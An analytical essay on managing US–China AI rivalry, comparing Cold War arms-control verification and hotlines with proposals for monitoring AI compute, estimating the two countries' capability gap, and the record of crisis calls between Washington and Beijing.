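The tools also worked less smoothly than their admirers remember. The hotline had existed for 16 years by November 1979, but Moscow seems to have learned about that month's false alarm from American newspapers. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply took almost three weeks. In it, a fairly junior official called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had tried to get the reply toned down because he thought it gratuitously insulting.

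Mueller's explanation is not much more comforting. He argues that the superpowers were satisfied with their share of the world, but Beijing does not accept Taiwan's separate status. The American threat to win a long war by outbuilding the enemy impressed Stalin, but it would impress Xi Jinping much less because China's factories outproduce America's. A hotline or an agreed definition of an AI incident would not change either of these conditions.

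*The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on how governments misremember nuclear crises, argues that overconfidence in controlling nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A president who thinks the Cold War proved these tools are enough to manage a crisis may be more willing to start one.

The tools can still be useful. A channel that halved a 1 per cent yearly risk would raise the chance of 45 quiet years from 64 to 80 per cent, a large gain for the cost of a telephone line. But nobody could detect that improvement by counting quiet years. Washington and Beijing would learn more from counting their false alarms, as Hart and Goldwater did, and from telling each other about the ones that caused no harm.

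## Can each side see what the other has built?

The superpowers needed most of the 1950s and 1960s to learn how to count each other's weapons. The views described so far differ on whether Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI, and whether they need to. Crisis channels hardly require it, because two governments can warn each other about an accident while knowing little about each other's models. MAIM does, because a threat to sabotage a rival on the verge of a breakout works only if the government making the threat can tell how close the rival is. Many critics of the Cold War comparison doubt that any government can tell.

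### How the superpowers learned to count

At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union made its fleet of jet bombers look larger than it was. The next year, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the entire fleet at a single base, but analysts assumed that other bases held similar numbers and overestimated the total. The US Air Force responded to this "bomber gap" by expanding its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960, further flights had shown that there was no gap.

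Americans then made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower, exaggerated Soviet missile strength. The Air Force did too, and even the CIA, which thought the United States was ahead, credited Moscow with far more missiles than it had. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a campaign theme in 1958. American Corona satellites settled the matter by photographing Soviet territory. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 working launchers for intercontinental missiles.

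The analysts who overcounted the bombers had good photographs but too few of them, and the Air Force had a reason to prefer a high count.

In May 1972 the two governments agreed to protect this spying. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side would check on the other using its "national technical means", which were satellites and other tools. Each promised not to interfere with the other's tools or use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. The Interim Agreement contains the same promises (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Neither agreement required a side to change how it already built things. The physicists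 Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

American and Soviet negotiators limited launchers because satellites could detect silos but not spare missiles in a warehouse or the number of warheads under a nose cone. Both sides kept to the limit but then put several warheads on each missile.

Even with good photographs, American officials could not always tell what they were looking at. The Interim Agreement banned work on new launchers after 1 July 1972, but American satellites later spotted new Soviet silos. Moscow said they were control centres for launching missiles from other silos. The photographs were useful partly because American officials could ask about them in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the Commission dealt with "ambiguous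 situations" as well as compliance. Washington eventually accepted Moscow's explanation, though the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still lists the silos among alleged Soviet breaches.

### What an outsider can see of AI

**Chips** are the easiest part of AI to count because so few companies can make the best ones. TSMC dominates the final packaging of advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes into them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, the ones an American analyst would most like to trace, but has not identified their owners.

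**Data centres** produce so much heat that large ones need cooling equipment visible to satellites. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for measuring computing, needs about 10 megawatts of power and a bank of cooling towers, on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below roughly nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual from above. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips whose owners aren't hiding them, but that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000.

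**Power draw** is a second clue, because a large AI site uses electricity steadily, day and night. But so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study reports how often it would mislead. A foreign government would also need the local electricity company's help to read the meter.

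**Training runs** are much harder to see. An outsider who finds a busy data centre does not know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. A cloud company can tell from the inside, and Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training there with 95 per cent accuracy. But the cloud customers involved were not trying to disguise anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were.

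**Algorithms** can't be seen on the landscape. A better training method lets the same chips produce a stronger model, and it may fit on a few pages. Limits on research would probably be the hardest to check, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an early attempt to work out how to check them.

Outsiders can see an unreleased AI model when its developer chooses to show it. For this reason, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of AI competition, assumes that rivals can observe what a firm has built only after a delay.

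Stolen model weights are the worst case because, unlike the theft of a missile, copying a file leaves the original in place. In every role-playing game described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves. A government could therefore count its rival's data centres exactly and still be badly wrong about what was running in them. The thief does need chips to run a stolen model, so a chip count at least gives an upper limit on how widely it could be used.

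### Nine times too high, or nine times too low

An analyst who wants to know how much AI a rival can build has to combine the parts that are visible with the parts that are not. A simple estimate of a rival's effective computing power is

*E* = *N* × *u* × *a*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *u* is the share of their capacity in use, and *a* is how much the rival's algorithms get out of each chip compared with one's own. Suppose the analyst's figure for chips may be off by a factor of 2 either way, the figure for utilisation by 1.5 and the figure for algorithms by 3.

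| | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of capacity in use | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ⅓ | 1 | 3 |
| Effective computing power, in chips | 6,700 | 60,000 | 540,000 |

The errors multiply to a factor of 9 (2 × 1.5 × 3), so the true figure could be anywhere from a ninth of the best estimate to nine times it, a range in which the highest figure is 81 times the lowest.

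Those extremes occur only if all three errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way of combining them (adding the squares of their logarithms, taking the square root and converting back) gives a typical error of about a factor of 3.9. But they may well not be independent, because a government that hides chips probably hides its best algorithms too.

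The example also shows that better satellites would help little. A perfect count of the chips would cut the largest possible error from 9 to 4.5, and the typical one from 3.9 to about 3.2. Perfect knowledge of the algorithms would cut these errors to 3 and 2.2. The factors are invented, but any plausible set in which algorithms are the biggest unknown gives the same ranking. A defence ministry that plans for the worst will plan for the figures in the right-hand column, as the US Air Force did with Soviet bombers.

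### How far apart are the two countries?

Governments can get round some of this by testing the finished models. The Pentagon could not borrow a Soviet missile to test it, but American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own machines. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April. CAISI (2026) compared 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, using a method psychologists developed for exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

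CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on familiar tests, scoring 97 and 100 per cent on one set of mathematics competition problems. On PortBench, a private test that asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78. Developers choose which results to publish, and test questions that circulate publicly can end up in a model's training data. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so its figure is more believable. But CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, and nobody in Beijing can rerun PortBench to check.

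Other tests from the middle of 2026 mostly suggest a gap of four to eight months. CAISI (2026) also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July and found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's equivalent of CAISI, found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

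The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes' overall score for K3 is based only on that test, so its margin of error is wide.

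Different tests can still produce very different estimates of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. A CNAS report translated on the Chinese site Huxiu put China 3 to 12 months behind. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) shows that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

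When tests are easy, percentage gaps understate the leader's advantage, because a model that already scores 97 has almost no room to pull further ahead. At the end of October Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, added harder tasks and more private tests to its index. According to an early December article on the Chinese site iFeng, a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests dropped sharply under the new ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the best Chinese model, stood twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. That is a gap of 28 per cent, whereas China Daily had put the gap at 3 per cent two months earlier. The writer of the iFeng article, who works in AI, thought the new tests were fairer and suspected that American companies had pulled away again.

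None of these numbers covers what the laboratories have not released. The true gap, in months, is roughly

true gap = published gap + *L*(US) − *L*(China),

where *L* is how long each country's companies hold a model before releasing it. With a published gap of eight months, if American companies hold their models for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is eleven months. If the holding times are the other way round, it is five. Outsiders do not know either holding time well, and both can change without notice. American companies have more reason to hold back a model they consider dangerous, while Chinese companies have used quick open releases to win users, so the published gap probably understates the American lead.

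Washington also gets the better view of the published models. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on American hardware with any settings it chose. In the Kimi K3 tests, the two institutes compared that model with American models that had their safeguards switched off. A Chinese tester who signs up for the public version of an American model may find that it refuses the task. Beijing may therefore know less about the best American models than Washington knows about the best Chinese ones. That would be the reverse of the Cold War, when the closed society was harder to see into.

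### Checking by agreement

Each side can use satellites and test the other's models without permission, but that would not be enough to verify a limit on AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at RAND, write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must check that a country used its declared computing as it says and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing. They find six largely separate ways to do this. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. The main methods are shown below.

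| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories, by appointment or by surprise | Possible now, but visits are labour-intensive and cannot watch continuously |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations, or answer inspectors' questions | Little preparation needed; success depends on how loyal the staff are to the violator |
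| Chip location checks | A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply | Software versions are near-term |
| On-chip metering | A counter in each chip records how much computing it has done | No working prototype |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
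| Power sensors | Meters estimate how much computing a site did, and inspectors compare the total with its declarations | Unsolved technical problems |
| Training records | A developer saves copies of a model during training, and inspectors rerun a sample of the steps to see whether they match | Research stage |

Location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal must travel there and back. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that American officials, exporters or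 auditors could have checks on chips' location, users and uses in place within about a year.

Inspectors could use power sensors and training records together to account for a site's chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator declares training and customer work that used 6.5 million, inspectors have 0.7 million left to explain, about as much as 1,000 chips running all month. Those chips may have been idle or broken, or the operator may have run something secret. Inspectors could catch a large violation, but a careful operator could hide a smaller one within the time normally lost to breakdowns.

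The methods that give the strongest evidence are also the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

Trust in the equipment is a separate obstacle. Chinese officials already worry that chips routed through the United States for testing could come back altered, and American inspectors would be just as wary of a counter inside a Chinese-made chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, without relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings are raw evidence, so someone still has to work out from them whether the owner broke a rule.

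Hidden chips limit all of this, because meters don't help with a site that inspectors don't know about. The stricter the agreement, the more hidden chips matter. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to pick out, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month but would need almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a loose limit, but they would be close to useless for the strictest one. Better algorithms also make smaller runs more dangerous, so a limit that governments could enforce today would have to fall over time to a level they could not enforce.

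Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip production to stay concentrated for some years, which would let inspectors follow each new chip from the factory. Ansari thinks the chance to do this is disappearing. Ansari's view looks closer to the truth for China, because Chinese-made chips already make up more than two-fifths of the AI chips shipped there, and a count that starts at TSMC would miss more of them each year.

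The checks closest to ready would also give information to only one side. Avellar and Grunewald designed theirs to enforce American export controls, though they think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. Washington would learn where China uses American chips, but Beijing would learn nothing about the United States. Cai's demand for reciprocity would rule out that arrangement as it stands.

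The SALT negotiators' modest approach might work better for AI. Washington and Beijing could promise not to camouflage data centres above 10 megawatts or interfere with the satellites that look for them, and set up a commission where each could ask about the other's puzzling buildings. This would need no new technology and no access to anyone's models. But a list of a rival's largest data centres is also a list of targets. American and Soviet leaders could tolerate photographs of their silos because their submarines would survive an attack. A government that fears sabotage has no equivalent reserve for its AI industry, and following Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse data centres would make them harder to count. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay visible and vulnerable, but a government that is ahead in AI has little reason to agree.

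### Can ignorance keep a race calm?

Some theorists of AI races dispute the assumption behind all this effort, that seeing more is better. In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a model of a race to build powerful AI, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In a simple version, each of two teams has a capability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose each team thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

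If both teams can see both capabilities, the one that is behind cuts its safety to zero, because it has nothing to lose. The leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead without losing the race. If the capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lead averages a third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount but makes a win worth less. These effects balance when safety is one half, which lowers the chance of disaster to a half. Armstrong and his colleagues found more generally that more information makes disaster more likely.

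An experiment gives the theory some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with varying levels of risk. Participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A player who could not see the score would not have that reason to take risks. People in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for the Politburo or the National Security Council, but Soviet behaviour after the missile gap looks similar. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, after Nikita Khrushchev had boasted for years that the Soviet Union was. Many historians count that exposure among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

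*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is about a different kind of uncertainty, over the technology itself. In its model, states race hardest when they are sure that superintelligence is possible. When they are moderately unsure, pausing is rational for both in more situations, because neither can be certain that sprinting would win anything. A government cannot easily choose to preserve this uncertainty, because every impressive new AI model reduces it for both governments at once.

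The bomber and missile gaps are strong evidence against the idea that ignorance of a rival's strength calms a race. American officials who did not know how many weapons Moscow had leaned towards the high end of the range, whereas the teams in the model settle on a middle guess. The United States built thousands of aircraft to counter a fleet that did not exist. Ignorance probably calms a race only when governments don't fear the worst, and rival militaries usually do.

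The model also leaves out verified agreements on safety. Its teams can learn how capable their rival is but not how careful it is, and they cannot make a deal. If each could check the other's level of safety, both could agree to a high one, and the team that was behind would know it could catch up without being less careful. Washington and Beijing mostly have information about each other's AI capabilities, which is the unhelpful kind. Public rankings show within days who has moved ahead, but almost nothing shows either government how carefully the other country's companies handle their unreleased models.

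## Do hotlines work between Washington and Beijing?

Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 so that each government could ask what the other was doing when it could not see for itself. Washington and Beijing have had one since 1998. Supporters of an AI incident channel usually point to the Moscow line, on which leaders mostly answered each other within a day. But the new channel will run to Beijing, which took between about 12 hours and more than a year to reply when American officials called after the crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023.

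### The teletype to Moscow

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) dates the idea of a direct line to 1958 at the latest. The United States and the Soviet Union took it up only after the Cuban missile crisis, when letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed the agreement on 20 June. Although it placed no limits on weapons, it was their first bilateral arms-control agreement.

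The United States proposed the hotline because it feared that, in a crisis, a government might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and respond quickly and out of proportion. Schelling also wanted the line to help stop a war that had already begun. He thought that if a general war started, it would probably be by accident or against both sides' wishes, and that they could hardly stop it without a way to talk.

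The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried typed messages, not speech. It connected teletype machines, which print at one end what someone types at the other. The main cable ran from the Pentagon through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated. Written messages left a record, gave the leaders a little time to think, and spared them from relying on interpreters working at speed. Operators tested the link every hour, and the Americans often used passages of literature as test messages. Engineers later added satellite links, then fax machines, and in 2008 a computer network for email.

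Leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in earnest on 5 June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote first, and President Johnson replied about an hour later. They exchanged 20 messages over six days. The most useful one went out on 8 June, after Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. The United States was about to send carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet radar operators might have thought the Americans were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate. Kosygin answered within about an hour that he had passed this on to Egypt.

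Two days later Kosygin used the same line to complain that Israel was still attacking Syria despite Johnson's assurances, and to warn of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe" if the fighting did not stop within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made matters worse at one critical moment. He also notes that neither leader used it in the tense weeks before the war, when it might have done more good.

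In the next Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline on 23 October 1973 to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The following night he sent a much more alarming message, which suggested that Soviet troops might go to Egypt without American agreement. The Soviet ambassador read it to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone. The Americans put their forces on alert around the world without telling Moscow, which found out for itself. The White House could have explained the alert over the hotline but preferred to let it alarm the Soviets. The Soviets sent no troops, and the two governments settled on a United Nations force that excluded both countries.

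The United States also used its hotline to Moscow to apply pressure. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, he and an aide sent a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. In December 1979, President Carter used the line to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Brezhnev replied the next day that the Afghan government had invited his troops. Carter publicly called that untrue, and the troops stayed for nine years.

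The hotline changed little in 1979 because the Soviets had invaded Afghanistan deliberately. It helped most after the attack on the USS *Liberty*, when Johnson had a true and simple explanation and Kosygin wanted to believe it. In both crises, the leaders at least answered each other. Both superpowers had allies in the Middle East who might drag them into a war, and either could be the next to need to explain itself.

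### Three crises with China

The American and Chinese presidents have had a voice line since April 1998, and their militaries have had one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. The two defence ministries also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998, which grew out of a tense encounter in 1994 between an American aircraft carrier and a Chinese submarine. The MMCA sets up meetings, not an emergency line, and has no equivalent of the rules that the US and Soviet navies accepted in 1972.

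| Crisis | Who called | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 7 May 1999 | President Clinton | President Jiang Zemin, a week later |
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 1 April 2001 | The US ambassador and military officers | An assistant foreign minister, in person, after about 12 hours |
| Shooting-down of a Chinese balloon, 4 February 2023 | Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary | The Chinese defence ministry refused the call; a Chinese defence minister first spoke to Austin 14 months later |

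In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had chosen the target using faulty maps, in the belief that it was a Yugoslav arms agency. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who would not take the call. Crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing, and China broke off military contacts. Clinton apologised by letter and on television, but Chinese state television did not broadcast the apologies until 11 May. By then the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, had demanded a formal apology, a full investigation with published findings, and punishment of those responsible.

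Clinton apologised again when Jiang came to the telephone on 14 May 1999, a week after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to Clinton's memoirs, Jiang did not think the president had ordered the attack but suspected that people in the Pentagon or the CIA had rigged the maps. An American envoy brought the results of the investigation to Beijing in June, and the Chinese government rejected them as unconvincing. The Americans had given their explanation several times by then, and a faster line would not have made Beijing believe it.

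A US Navy EP-3 spy plane was flying about 70 nautical miles off the Chinese island of Hainan when it collided with a Chinese fighter sent to shadow it. The Americans said the fighter came too close, while the Chinese said the EP-3 swerved into it. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not return his calls. That evening he met Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister. China held the crew for 11 days, until Prueher wrote a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing.

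In China's account of the same 12 hours, a foreign spy plane had killed a pilot and landed uninvited at a military airfield. That Sunday, American commanders publicly asked for their aircraft back while Beijing was still looking for the pilot. From that point of view, Washington owed an apology, and a quick, businesslike call about the crew would have treated the pilot's death as a side issue.

American officials began tracking a Chinese balloon in late January 2023, and on 3 February the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke by telephone to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. China called the balloon a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, and Wang urged both sides to communicate promptly and avoid misjudgement. The next day an American fighter shot the balloon down, and the office of the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei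 Fenghe. China's defence ministry refused. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, later said that the shooting-down was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

In 1999 and 2023, Beijing knew who was calling and why, and decided not to talk yet. American officials like to say that the phone rings and nobody picks it up, but that describes only the 2001 crisis well. In all three crises, Chinese diplomats were easier to reach than Chinese military officers, which gives some support to Elmgren and Koh's wish to put civilian agencies at both ends of an AI line.

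### Why Beijing does not answer

Many American officials blame unanswered calls on the way the Chinese system makes decisions. The army belongs to the Communist Party and takes orders from the Central Military Commission, which the party's leader normally chairs. Anything an officer says on the telephone may commit the leadership before it has agreed on a position. The defence minister, whom American defence secretaries usually ask for, does not command troops. This account explains fairly well why Chinese generals did not respond to American calls in April 2001. Reports had to come up from Hainan, where local commanders had an obvious interest in how they described events.

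Delay at the top cannot be the only explanation, though. Jiang was China's top leader in 1999, and he consulted his colleagues on the day of the bombing, yet he waited six more days to take Clinton's call. The defence ministry also decided fairly quickly about Austin's call.

Both refusals look more like messages in themselves. Beijing often treats contact as something the other side must earn, so withholding it shows anger without giving up or risking much. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled a planned call between theatre commanders, a round of defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023, had been under American sanctions since 2018. Beijing said Washington could hardly ask for a meeting while the sanctions stood. That objection had some logic, and it helps explain why the gap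 lasted 14 months.

Americans find it perverse to cut contacts in a crisis, when the two sides most need to talk. But Washington has done similar things. It took almost three weeks to answer Brezhnev's private letter about the false alarm of November 1979, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest at Chinese bases in the South China Sea. However, the United States has usually cut contacts it considered rewards and kept emergency lines open, while China distinguishes less between the two.

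The Chinese objection that is hardest to answer is that making military encounters safer encourages the American patrols that lead to them. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol close to China. China says foreign forces need its consent to spy within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the United States disagrees. Chinese officials complain that rules for handling encounters safely are like a seat belt for a speeding driver, who will then drive faster. Li told a conference in Singapore in 2023 that the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. The dispute has also disrupted routine talks, and in December 2020 Chinese officers did not appear for an MMCA session. The Americans said China had broken its word, and a Chinese naval officer replied that the Americans had tried to force their own agenda on the meeting.

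According to the seat-belt argument, a safety line would lead the United States to fly more patrols. If the line halved the chance that any one patrol led to a crisis, but the United States then flew twice as many, China would be no safer. There is little sign that this would happen. American spy planes flew near China for decades before any agreement, and they resumed flights within about a month of the EP-3 crew's return home. The argument is stronger politically. Each time Chinese officers discuss how an American patrol should behave, they come a little closer to accepting that it is allowed to be there. Beijing gives something up by talking, while the United States, which wants its patrols to look normal, gains whether or not a crisis ever comes.

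This objection applies only partly to AI. China could take a warning about stolen model weights without accepting an American presence anywhere. But taking a call to explain a stray American drone in the South China Sea would mean accepting that presence, and a Chinese officer might well refuse to discuss the drone's malfunction without also discussing why it was there.

### What silence tells the caller

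The meaning of an unanswered call depends on how often the other side normally answers. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China caused some damage on purpose, and suppose a guilty government would ignore nine calls in ten. If an innocent government would answer nine calls in ten, silence raises the official's suspicion to 50 per cent, and an answer lowers it to about 1 per cent. If an innocent government would answer only one call in five, silence raises the suspicion to just 11 per cent, and an answer lowers it to about 5 per cent.

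Because China often leaves calls unanswered, its silence is less alarming, but the hotline is also a poor way to tell an accident from an attack. Partial improvement could create a new risk. If Washington came to expect prompt answers after a few good years and a new agreement, it could mistake a single refusal made out of anger for a sign of guilt.

Beijing does sometimes take a call at once. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack in the last weeks of President Trump's first term. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States would not attack. Li took that call and another on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Milley later told Congress that senior defence officials had known about the calls and that he had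 meant to calm things down.

Milley's two calls were the most like those the Cold War planners had in mind, and they went through. In the other three cases, in 1999, 2001 and 2023, Beijing believed it had been wronged and wanted Washington to feel its anger. In 2020 it was worried, and Milley was offering the reassurance it wanted. Perhaps Chinese leaders answer when they are frightened but not when they are offended. Two calls to one general are weak evidence for this, and a serious AI accident in China caused by an American system would probably leave them both frightened and offended.

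### The lines in 2026

The two presidents restored military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. By the end of 2024, defence ministers, theatre commanders and delegations under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement were all talking again. In November 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he and his counterpart, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up channels to keep incidents from escalating, although the two militaries had already had a telephone link for 17 years.

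At the Washington summit of September 2026, the governments promised to speed this work up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, under which the militaries are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The list puts the AI incident channel under a separate heading, so the two channels are developing in parallel.

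Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to take the military side forward. According to the American announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American delegation, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese one. Officials at that level can write the procedure for a call, but they would not decide whether to answer it. The Americans describe the meetings as annual, but a Chinese spokesman, Chen Xi, called this one the fourth in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). If he was counting from the first such talks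 in October 2020, they have not taken place every year.

The memorandum is still delayed. In mid-November the Russian news site Profile.ru (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the Trump administration were holding up the talks, while negotiators tried to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. China Military Online's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions trade, drugs, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, but no military memorandum. An anonymous, third-hand report is weak evidence about who is to blame for the delay, but it gives some reason to question the common American assumption that only Beijing hesitates.

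The oldest arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), is working normally for now. From 18 to 20 November 2026, officers from both sides held the year's main MMCA session in Shanghai, where they reviewed how well pilots and captains had followed a set of safety rules from 2014 and exchanged ideas for the 2027 talks (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026). A Chinese military specialist quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that regular talks could reduce miscalculation and that emergency mechanisms could stop an unexpected incident from escalating, which is much the same argument that American supporters of hotlines make.

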